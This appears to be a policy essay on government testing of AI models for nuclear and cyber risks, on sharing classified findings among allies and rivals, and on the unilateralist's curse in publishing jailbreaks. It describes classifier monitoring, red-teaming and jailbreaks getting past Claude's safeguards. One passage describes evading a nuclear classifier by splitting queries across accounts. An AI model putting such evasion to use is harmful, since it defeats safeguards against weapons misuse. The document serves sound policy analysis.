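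In August 2025, Anthropic announced that a classifier had labeled 96.2% of the prompts in a preliminary test correctly. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the harmless queries. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, but later corrected the error.

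Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so dividing the overall error rate by the miss rate gives the share of prompts that were harmful, about 73% (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%.

Even a low false-positive rate could cause trouble, because very few people who ask about nuclear physics want a bomb. Among 10,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, perhaps ten are concerning. The classifier would probably catch nine or ten of them. If it also flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 100 false alarms, and roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong.

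Anthropic saw false alarms once it began using the classifier. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier flagged Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, though their prompts were deliberately concerning.

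The results are weaker evidence that the classifier would catch a careful adversary. NNSA's examples shaped both the classifier and the prompts Anthropic used to test it, so the score may partly measure how closely the two matched. Someone who split a weapons project into innocent-looking physics questions and asked them from several accounts would be much harder to catch, and Anthropic reported no test of that kind.

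At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was using the classifier experimentally on some of Claude's traffic. It offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool.

### What has the government added since?

President Joe Biden had wanted NNSA to test many more models. His *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* of October 2024 gave the Energy Department 120 days to seek the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks. The plan included classified tests with Restricted Data, automated evaluations that the department would update regularly, and an interface for human red teamers.

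In November the US AI Safety Institute created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, whose responsibilities include nuclear security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories among the founding members, along with the Defense and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

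Progress on rapid nuclear testing seems to have been slow. In NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), officials praised experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, for helping to shape "a methodology that has transformed NNSA's understanding of AI-related risks", but did not describe it. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, limited infrastructure still prevented "rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The fund's project to fix this began in December 2025, about ten months after Biden's deadline. The project's $28.4 million also has to pay for better wildfire monitoring and software for radiological emergencies.

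Other developers have since agreed to government testing, though not necessarily on nuclear weapons. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reported in spring 2026 that the three companies' agreements allow testing in classified environments. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, TRAINS would carry out the evaluations, but NIST said the evaluations would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Trump's executive order in June concerned only cyber capabilities.

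NNSA still plans to test AI models' nuclear knowledge. In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, it proposes to develop and keep experts who can provide "timely evaluations" of frontier models' radiological and nuclear knowledge "at appropriate classification levels". The proposal does not distinguish American models from Chinese ones or hosted models from open-weight ones. It could be read broadly to cover them all, but it does not commit NNSA to testing any particular model. The classified Energy Department programme that CNAS proposed would specifically target Chinese systems.

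The partnership with Anthropic is in doubt. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered most federal agencies to immediately stop using the company's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Livermore had made Claude available to its staff of nearly 10,000, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The spokesperson did not say what the review meant for NNSA's tests of Claude.

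Developers' recent reports contain little about nuclear risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on chemical and biological evaluations but none on nuclear ones. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes tests for "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear" risks, but the questions used to measure hazardous knowledge consisted of 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The companies may hold classified nuclear results that they cannot mention, or they may consider the other weapons more urgent.

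### Does a model have any nuclear secrets?

In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked whether the classifier would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organization, called Anthropic's promise a magic trick and "security theater". Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a model's abilities depend on the quality of its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

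She is probably right about secrets that a model could only repeat from its training data. Commercial developers train mainly on public text and have no obvious way to get current warhead designs. Secrets sometimes end up in public places, as at the Los Alamos library in the 1970s, but a developer could not count on finding them and would not know which documents to believe.

Her argument works less well for information that a model could put together itself. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought an author could add something dangerous just by choosing and combining public facts. A language model can search far more literature than a freelance writer can, and newer models are better at original work. Anthropic said its September models had "improved capabilities for novel mathematical and scientific reasoning". A model might therefore work out secret information that appears nowhere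 in its training data.

This is a good reason to test models, but it does not show that anyone has found a dangerous one. If Claude only repeated textbooks, Khlaaf's criticism of the classifier looks much stronger, but if it produced useful combinations of public facts, she underestimated the risk. NNSA presumably knows which is true, but it cannot settle the argument publicly without disclosing its main finding. The public has an accuracy figure for the classifier but no evidence of how much risk there was for it to reduce.

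Most of the work of building a weapon would also remain after someone had a correct design. OpenAI pointed out that governments tightly control the nuclear material a weapon needs, and that the facilities for producing it are expensive and hard to hide. Better advice from an AI model would probably help a state that already has laboratories and engineers more than it would help a small group.

### What could another nuclear state find out?

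Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has people who could judge at least some of a model's answers about them. France could download GLM-5.3, run it on a secure network and ask it secret questions without telling Washington or Z.ai. France would not need the American test items, because its own weapons scientists could write new ones. American classification would not stop the French government from publishing the result.

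Testing a hosted American model would be harder. French experts could ask it unclassified questions through a customer account, but classified questions would send secrets to the developer's servers. For those, they would need a secure copy like the one NNSA used, and the developer would have to agree to supply it. The US government could probably block the transfer. Britain may have a better chance than France of getting a copy because it already shares nuclear information with the United States.

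Publishing would be risky for the testing state as well. If France announced that a model's warhead advice was accurate, the announcement would help any country that wanted a first bomb and might reveal something about French weapons. Most nuclear-armed governments don't want more countries to get nuclear weapons. This interest protects a nuclear finding abroad better than American law does, though it would not restrain a government that wanted to help a friendly state get the bomb. Such a government would be more likely to share the information privately than to publish it.

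A country without nuclear weapons could announce the same conclusion, but other governments would have less reason to believe it. Its scientists could show that a model answered forbidden questions in detail, which is a finding about safeguards that anyone can check, but they could not easily show that the answers were right.

### What about downloaded models?

Anthropic's classifier monitors conversations on Anthropic's service, so it has no effect on someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computers. A company that hosts Chinese models for customers could add a similar filter, but a user who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

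Khlaaf's point about training data suggests a safeguard that would remain in downloaded copies of a model. A developer could remove sensitive nuclear documents before training, so the model would never learn them. This would work best for rare documents and poorly for ordinary physics, which the model needs for legitimate work. NNSA could help by telling developers which documents to remove, but such a list would reveal which ones are most valuable, and American officials would be unlikely to want to give it to Z.ai.

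NNSA can test an open-weight model in complete secrecy because it can copy the weights to a classified network without ever contacting the developer. But it would have few good uses for an alarming result, because it could not recall the model, and warning the public would show would-be bomb makers which model to trust. It could brief other parts of the government and perhaps approach the developer privately before the next release.

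Controls on nuclear material would still work no matter which AI model someone had used. The Energy Department's 2027 budget request includes money to remove surplus highly enriched uranium and plutonium from partner countries and to detect smuggling.

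## Can governments share sensitive findings without publishing them?

If NNSA learned something alarming about a model's nuclear knowledge, it could probably tell British weapons scientists without telling the public, because the two governments have exchanged nuclear secrets since 1958. Their signals intelligence agencies have shared intercepted messages for even longer. Both arrangements work best when the partner has no other way to get the information, but partners can often get findings about AI models in other ways.

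### Signals intelligence and the Five Eyes

On March 5, 1946, Britain and the United States signed a secret agreement on signals intelligence, which means intercepting and decoding foreign communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade. The pact became the UKUSA agreement, and the five countries are now known as the Five Eyes.

The partners exchange raw intercepts, translations and the results of codebreaking. They share by default. Under the 1946 text, a party needs the other's consent to exclude some of its work, but it only has to notify the other to withhold its methods. The exchange is valuable because an intercept station in Australia picks up signals that one in England cannot.

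Only officials with the right clearance and a need to know may see the material, and markings on American documents show which countries' officials may read them. In 1946 the two sides also promised to keep the agreement's existence secret, and they released the text in 2010.

When trust fails, partners usually share less instead of ending the agreement. In 1985, after New Zealand refused visits by ships that might carry nuclear weapons, the United States cut much of the intelligence it supplied. In 2017, British police stopped giving American officials information about the Manchester Arena bombing because details had appeared in the American press. They resumed about a day later, after receiving assurances.

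### The third-party rule

Under the third-party rule, a state that receives intelligence may not pass it on without the originator's consent. If the United States tells the United Kingdom something in confidence, the United Kingdom cannot tell Germany or publish it without US consent. The UKUSA agreement includes a version of the rule, but no international court enforces it. States follow it mainly because they want to keep receiving intelligence.

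Courts can override the rule, as a British case shows. Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay, sought the release of seven paragraphs summarizing what American officials had told British intelligence about his treatment. The Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, argued that publication would break the rule and endanger future sharing. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication, partly because an American judge had already published findings about the same mistreatment. The White House complained, but the two countries continued to share intelligence. In 2013 Parliament limited the courts' power to order such disclosures.

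The rule also covers only information a state has received, so a German institute that tests a model itself needs nobody's consent to publish. A British institute that has already seen a secret American score could be less free to do so. If it then ran its own test and wanted to publish a similar result, American officials might suspect that their information had guided the test. The institute could protect itself by finishing its test and recording the result before looking at the American one.

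### The 1958 nuclear agreement

British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, but the US Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Trust suffered again in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain continued alone and tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

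In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to allow the exchange of weapons design information with allies that had already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. The United States and the United Kingdom signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. It covers classified information on weapons design and submarine reactors, and a 1959 amendment added nuclear materials and non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. Recipients must be authorized, and neither government may pass the information to another country without the other's consent. In 2024 the two governments made the agreement indefinite.

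The twelve-year break forced Britain to repeat expensive work but did not stop it from building the bomb. Britain's success made sharing more acceptable to the United States, because a partner that can already build hydrogen bombs learns less from American secrets. An AI institute with its own specialists and tests would be an attractive partner for the same reason, though it would also need American help the least.

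### What the AI institutes share

On April 1, 2024, the American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. Their new institutes would develop tests together, exchange staff and share information about the capabilities and risks of models. They also planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. The memorandum was a political commitment and lacked the legal force of the nuclear agreement.

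The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release that year. They published their reports 28 days after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it had tested. o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model in the comparison solved. The institutes also reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most cases. Confidentiality before release therefore did not stop them from publishing headline results and scores afterwards.

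In September 2025 the two governments signed a wider technology deal and promised to advance the institutes' partnership through work on measurement, research on advanced models and staff exchanges. The US government reportedly suspended the deal that December over unrelated trade disputes. The institutes still assessed Kimi K3 together the following July, but by September UK AISI had reportedly missed out on pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

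The Five Eyes publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks in June 2026. The alliance urged organizations to strengthen their defences before an incident became a major operational and financial problem (Nichols, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat "crises"*). Assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. The five governments may have exchanged secret test results beforehand, but they did not need them to reach this conclusion, because UK AISI had already reported in April that a model could complete a simulated attack on a company network.

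### How well do the precedents fit?

Five Eyes members follow the third-party rule because a partner that breaks it may lose intelligence it cannot replace. The threat of being cut off is weak for tests of a downloadable model. If the US stopped sending the UK its scores for GLM-5.3, UK AISI could download the model and test it. The threat is stronger for findings that depend on scarce access or expertise, such as tests of an unreleased model, tests with the filters off, or answers that only a weapons scientist can judge.

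The Five Eyes also has the wrong membership, because it includes only four of the International Network's ten members: the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The other six are the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. New Zealand is in the Five Eyes but not in the Network. The United States could share beyond the Five Eyes, because it has separate agreements for protecting military secrets with some of the other Network members, including Japan and South Korea. But the Network could not easily use classified results in its joint exercises. When Singapore's maths score differed from the American one in 2024, the teams found the fault by reading each other's logs. They could not have done that if half of them had lacked permission to see the logs.

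A private company also holds much of the information. The developer of a hosted model can run the same tests as a government, often earlier and with deeper access, whereas the target of traditional signals intelligence usually does not know what the eavesdroppers have learned. The developer may also have customers, staff and official contacts in most of the countries concerned. The third-party rule is a promise between governments, so officials need a contract, a legal order or the developer's goodwill to stop the company from telling others.

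### The encryption warning of December 2026

Goodwill seems to have been enough in the summer of 2026, when AI companies began privately telling American officials about weaknesses in encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the American testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the findings stayed secret for months.

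On December 2, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Separately, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a working attack, so waiting until then to switch would leave old messages exposed.

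The NSA also listed encryption methods that operators should remove, including some widely used for websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not call those methods broken, and it had not approved any of them for national security systems, so readers cannot tell from the list which systems the discoveries affect.

Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Many readers thought the agencies were referring to it. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that they were not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery behind the warning was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms, which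 are already in use.

Whitehouse said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms, and he deferred to the NSA on who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. One would expect a recipient to behave this way under the third-party rule. But he also clarified a point that the NSA had left vague the day before, and it is unknown whether he had American permission to do so.

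Allied governments differed in how much they said publicly about the finding. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Australian agencies and eight large technology companies alongside the American and British agencies that called for faster action. The NCSC told British organizations to act urgently but kept its existing timetable, which ends in 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) refers only to AI research that "could affect the security of some types of cryptography" and does not mention a secret discovery. Canada may know as much as Britain but have chosen to reveal less, or it may have been told less.

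### Did AI make the discoveries?

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI stated jointly that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", and that the companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also confirmed that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

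The wording doesn't specify how the researchers and the models divided the work. But the models clearly contributed something important, because the companies described the work as tests of their models' abilities in cryptography. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes both the published and the unpublished findings as discoveries made with AI systems.

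The public still does not know which standards are affected or whether the discoveries weaken them slightly or break them completely. The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. This secrecy is easier to defend than most, because attackers learn little from most hacking results beyond which model to use, while naming the algorithm here would show every capable mathematician where to look. Even the vague announcement helped rivals somewhat, because they learned that a search was likely to succeed. The agencies presumably accepted this risk because replacing encryption takes years.

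| Case | Shared in confidence | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Access to the models before release | Headline results and scores |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The two institutes' working results | Headline result, scores and a description of the tests |
| Five Eyes warning, June 2026 | Unknown | General warning and advice |
| Encryption discoveries, December 2026 | Enough for Britain to call the discovery valid | Existence of the discoveries, without algorithms or methods |

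The findings stayed secret because few people had them. The models were unreleased, so no foreign customer could repeat the tests, and both companies cooperated with the government. Yet the companies had found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third laboratory with a similar model could find them too. The companies made the same point, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". How long the findings stay secret probably depends more on how quickly other developers catch up than on how well the Five Eyes guard them.

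VandeHei, who names no sources, writes that American officials also feared that China might steal the work, and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it. On December 8 the NSA rejected reports that it had made such a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). In their joint statement, the companies argued against slowing legitimate research but did not say whether anyone had asked them to, so the statement is consistent with either account.

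### The cost to those left out

Partial disclosure caused a lot of confusion. Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). But Johnson describes a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the warnings also rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements to calm the public. Officials could have avoided some of this, without helping an attacker much, by saying on December 2 that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's papers and did not affect the new standards.

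Governments outside the Five Eyes had to decide how far to trust a warning they could not check. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it shared the American concerns, and that German authorities did not rule out shortening their own deadlines. Europe can act on trust fairly easily in this case because it was already planning to replace the old encryption. A government would find it much harder to ban a popular model or shut down a power station's software because of evidence it could not see. UNN's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ* (2026), relaying a Politico story, reports that European experts already fear dependence on American intelligence.

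Under the third-party rule, Britain would need American consent to brief Germany, even privately. The companies could brief German officials directly, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were consulting the US government on disclosure. A German team with a strong enough model might make the discovery independently, but until then Germany depends on what the Americans choose to tell it.

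### Sharing between rivals

The United States and China have no agreement like UKUSA, and neither would trust the other with its test items. But they have discussed AI officially. In Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments began a new dialogue on AI in May 2026.

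Governments could not safely give each other dangerous outputs, such as working exploits. Test items are nearly as sensitive, and a score means little without them. The best thing to share is the general conclusion. An American official could tell a Chinese counterpart that a Chinese model gives strangers serious help with cyberattacks, without explaining how the testers found out. Saying the same about warheads would be unwise, because it would confirm that the model's advice was accurate.

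Governments have agreed before to share warnings without technical details. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, but neither had to describe how its weapons worked. Washington and Beijing could similarly warn each other when an AI agent attacks systems outside its test environment, especially if the other government might mistake the attack for a deliberate one.

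For models already on sale, a private channel would add little, because testers in each country already publish results on the other's models. Private warnings would be most useful before a developer releases a model's weights. The American and British institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. If they had found something much worse, a call to Beijing that day might have delayed the release.

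Chinese officials might have suspected that the warning was an attempt to hold back a competitor. But Moonshot could have checked it before the release by running ExploitBench, which is public, on its own model.

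## Why does adding evaluators make disclosure more likely?

A private warning keeps a finding out of public view only while everyone else who has the finding stays silent. Each additional evaluator makes that less likely, because it takes only one to publish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when well-meaning people each act on their own judgement, they take a harmful step too often, because whoever most overestimates its benefits decides for everybody. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

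The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The paper leaves open whether the magazine was wrong to publish the article.

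### A worked example

Suppose several institutes in different countries independently find the same jailbreak. Publishing it would warn the model's users and push the developer to fix it, but would also give criminals a tool. Let V be the true net value to the world of publishing the jailbreak, which is negative if the harm outweighs the good. Nobody knows V, so each institute makes its own estimate, which equals V plus an error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero.

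Let V be −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Publishing is therefore harmful, by about as much as a typical institute's error. A single institute publishes wrongly only if its error is greater than +1, which lifts its estimate above zero. About 16% of the errors in a normal distribution are that large:

p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16,

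where Φ(x) is the share of the distribution below x.

One institute therefore stays silent with a probability of 0.84. With five institutes, the jailbreak stays secret only if all five stay silent. Their errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply: 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42. In the other 58% of cases, at least one institute publishes. With ten institutes, the chance that all stay silent is 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, and the chance of publication is 82%. For n institutes, the chance is

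P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Each of the ten institutes is as careful as the single institute was. The average of their estimates is probably close to the true value, but disclosure depends on the highest estimate. When the true value is −1, the highest of ten estimates averages about +0.5.

The opposite mistake, keeping a useful finding secret, is very unlikely, because if V is +1, all ten institutes would have to be too pessimistic at once. Adding evaluators therefore makes publication more likely whether the finding is useful or harmful, which is a problem only when it is harmful.

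### How cautious should one evaluator be?

Institutes can compensate by publishing only when their estimate is well above zero. For ten institutes together to run the same 16% risk as a single institute, the probability that all ten stay silent must be 0.84. Each must then stay silent with probability 0.84^(1/10), or about 0.983, which leaves a 1.7% chance of publishing wrongly. Only 1.7% of errors exceed about 2.1, and since the truth is −1, an error of 2.1 produces an estimate of 1.1. Ten institutes that each publish only above about 1.1 therefore make the mistake as often as one institute that publishes at anything above zero.

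This caution does little harm if there really are ten institutes. When V is +1, at least one of them would still publish more than 99% of the time. But an institute that is alone and wrongly assumes there are nine others would publish a useful finding only 45% of the time, instead of 84%. Evaluators in rival states usually have to guess how many others there are.

Bostrom and colleagues derive a similar rule for cases where V could be anything around zero. The best threshold rises from 0 for one evaluator to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. They reason that an evaluator's decision matters only if all the others have decided against publishing, so each evaluator should estimate the value of publication on the assumption that the others think it a bad idea.

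*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who reason this way would not always publish when their own estimate was favourable. In the post's model, publishing a paper is either good or bad, with equal odds, and each person gets a private impression that is right 75% of the time. With 15 people, one stable outcome is that those with a favourable impression publish only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone acted on their first impression, but a good paper stays unpublished 18% of the time. Sharing their impressions and taking a majority vote would work much better than reasoning separately, because the vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

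People only partly correct for the winner's curse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with a bidding experiment from 1994. When there was a winner's curse, people bid 3.78 on average, though fully rational bidders would have bid about 3. When there was none, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational amount. The LessWrong post cites evidence that firms in American federal auctions corrected for the curse much better. But those firms had money at stake and could learn from earlier auctions, while an institute that publishes a hazardous finding may never discover whether it was right.

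### Could rival states use the remedies?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: people in this position should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse. They can share their evidence and reasoning, correct their own estimates as described above, or let the group decide even if they still disagree. The group could vote or leave the decision to one arbitrary member. (The paper's example is the tallest.)

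For five evaluators with the same errors as before, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Harmful finding published (V = −1) | Useful finding published (V = +1) | What the evaluators need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | Over 99% | Nothing |
| Each waits for an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 99% | The number of others with the finding |
| One member, chosen by lot, decides | 16% | 84% | An agreement that all obey |
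| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | Contact, and a result that all obey |
| Publish if the average estimate is positive | 1% | 99% | Contact and honest estimates |
| All must agree | Under 1% | 42% | Contact, and a result that all obey |

The best rules require contact, which rival states with secret findings lack. An American institute cannot ask Shanghai AI Laboratory whether a classified jailbreak should stay secret without revealing that it exists. Bostrom and colleagues recognize that sharing the information may itself be the disputed step. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), suggests that people who hold a secret could imagine how others would vote if they knew it. That requires no contact, but an official in Washington may badly misjudge what evaluators in Beijing would want.

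Deferring to national law is easier, but it moves the problem from institutes to countries, because the country that views publication most favourably will allow it. Suppose five of the ten institutes are American and a secrecy law makes them act as one. Six independent decisions remain, and the chance of harmful publication falls only from 82% to 65%.

States could agree in advance on who decides whether to disclose a finding, and such a rule could work even if nobody knows who else has the finding. For example, the government of the developer's home country could always decide. But the US government would then control findings about American models and the Chinese government those about Chinese models, and neither would trust the other to be fair. It is probably easier to get evaluators to report a flaw to the developer and wait before publishing, which is called coordinated disclosure.

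Scientists have restrained themselves before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. They belonged to one profession in one country and their work was not secret, so their success is weak evidence about whether rival governments could do the same.

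### Do AI evaluators fit the model?

The calculation assumes independent errors, but evaluators often share training, values and sources. If half the variance in their errors comes from a mistake they all share, the chance that at least one of ten publishes wrongly falls from 82% to about 54%. If their errors are identical, it falls to 16%. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make voting and averaging less useful, because neither can cancel a mistake that everyone makes. These errors concern the value of publishing, so two institutes can agree that a model writes exploits and still disagree on whether to tell anyone.

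The model also assumes that every tester wants what is best for the world. Some of the companies that tested DeepSeek-R1 sold security products, and a state laboratory may want to embarrass a rival's industry. Such a tester might publish even with a perfect estimate of V, and learning that all the others disagree would not change its decision. Better reasoning won't help with these testers, so governments need incentives or agreements.

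A larger problem is the model's assumption that the number of evaluators and the harm of publishing are unrelated. If ten institutes can find a jailbreak, it is probably easy to find, and criminals may already have it. Publication would then be less harmful in the cases where it is more likely. But this depends on who the criminals are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that sharing easily discovered information is fairly safe if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, because they probably have it or will find it. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, since many of them would not have found it themselves. Jailbreaks of popular chatbots seem closer to the second situation.

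Defenders also use what evaluators publish, and this benefit is easy to underestimate. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. Few other groups could then study the toxin or develop a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received the bacteria and found that an existing antitoxin did neutralize the toxin. Secrecy had made the mistake harder to catch, and classified test logs could hide a faulty setup in the same way.

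### Publishing one layer at a time

Each layer of a finding has its own V. If V is −3 for releasing a working exploit, the chance that at least one of ten well-meaning evaluators releases it is only about 1.3%, because almost anyone can see that it is a bad idea. The curse is strongest for layers that are only slightly harmful to release, such as a detailed score or a test method, because a modest error can make them look worth publishing. But the 1.3% figure is based on errors following a normal distribution, in which huge misjudgements are rare. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that people's views differ most on unlikely disasters, since there is little data to settle them.

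For headline results, V may well be positive. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that publishing evaluation results and test tasks significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it attracts more investment to the field. If so, additional evaluators help by making such results hard to suppress. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) is more cautious, warning that developers who learn they are behind may cut corners on safety to catch up, and that others could use published test sets to train more dangerous models.

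Recent proposals mostly favour publishing some layers and withholding others:

- *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) considers some research on dangerous-capability tests to be in the common interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive.
- *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends that for the most hazardous details a third party attest to what the developer leaves out.
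- Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to share general insights widely and give detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies, with access depending on security clearance or legal mandate.
- Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure and a formal procedure for judging disputed hazards.

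Unlike voting or drawing lots, partial disclosure helps even if nobody else cooperates. An optimistic evaluator who would otherwise publish everything can warn the public with a headline result and keep the exploit private. But outsiders can then check less. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* notes that more detail makes it easier for other researchers to replicate and compare studies. Such checks are already scarce. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent test of its main claim. An attestation also persuades only readers who trust the signer, and a Chinese laboratory may not trust an American auditor.

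### Is acting alone usually harmful?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record is awkward for their argument, because progress often came from mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, builds on this admission. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would add another obstacle. It also argues that people widely understand the danger of weapons technology, and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor there. Bostrom and colleagues had partly answered this in advance, writing that if people were once too deferential, the curse may have helped to offset that, but it could still do harm in a field where scientists now win prizes for being first.

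Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the curse but doubts that the curse matters much where institutions catch mistakes later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many stages of testing follow. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he said future AI fits all three. Publishing a jailbreak of an open-weight model fits this description well, because no later stage of testing or repair protects the public.

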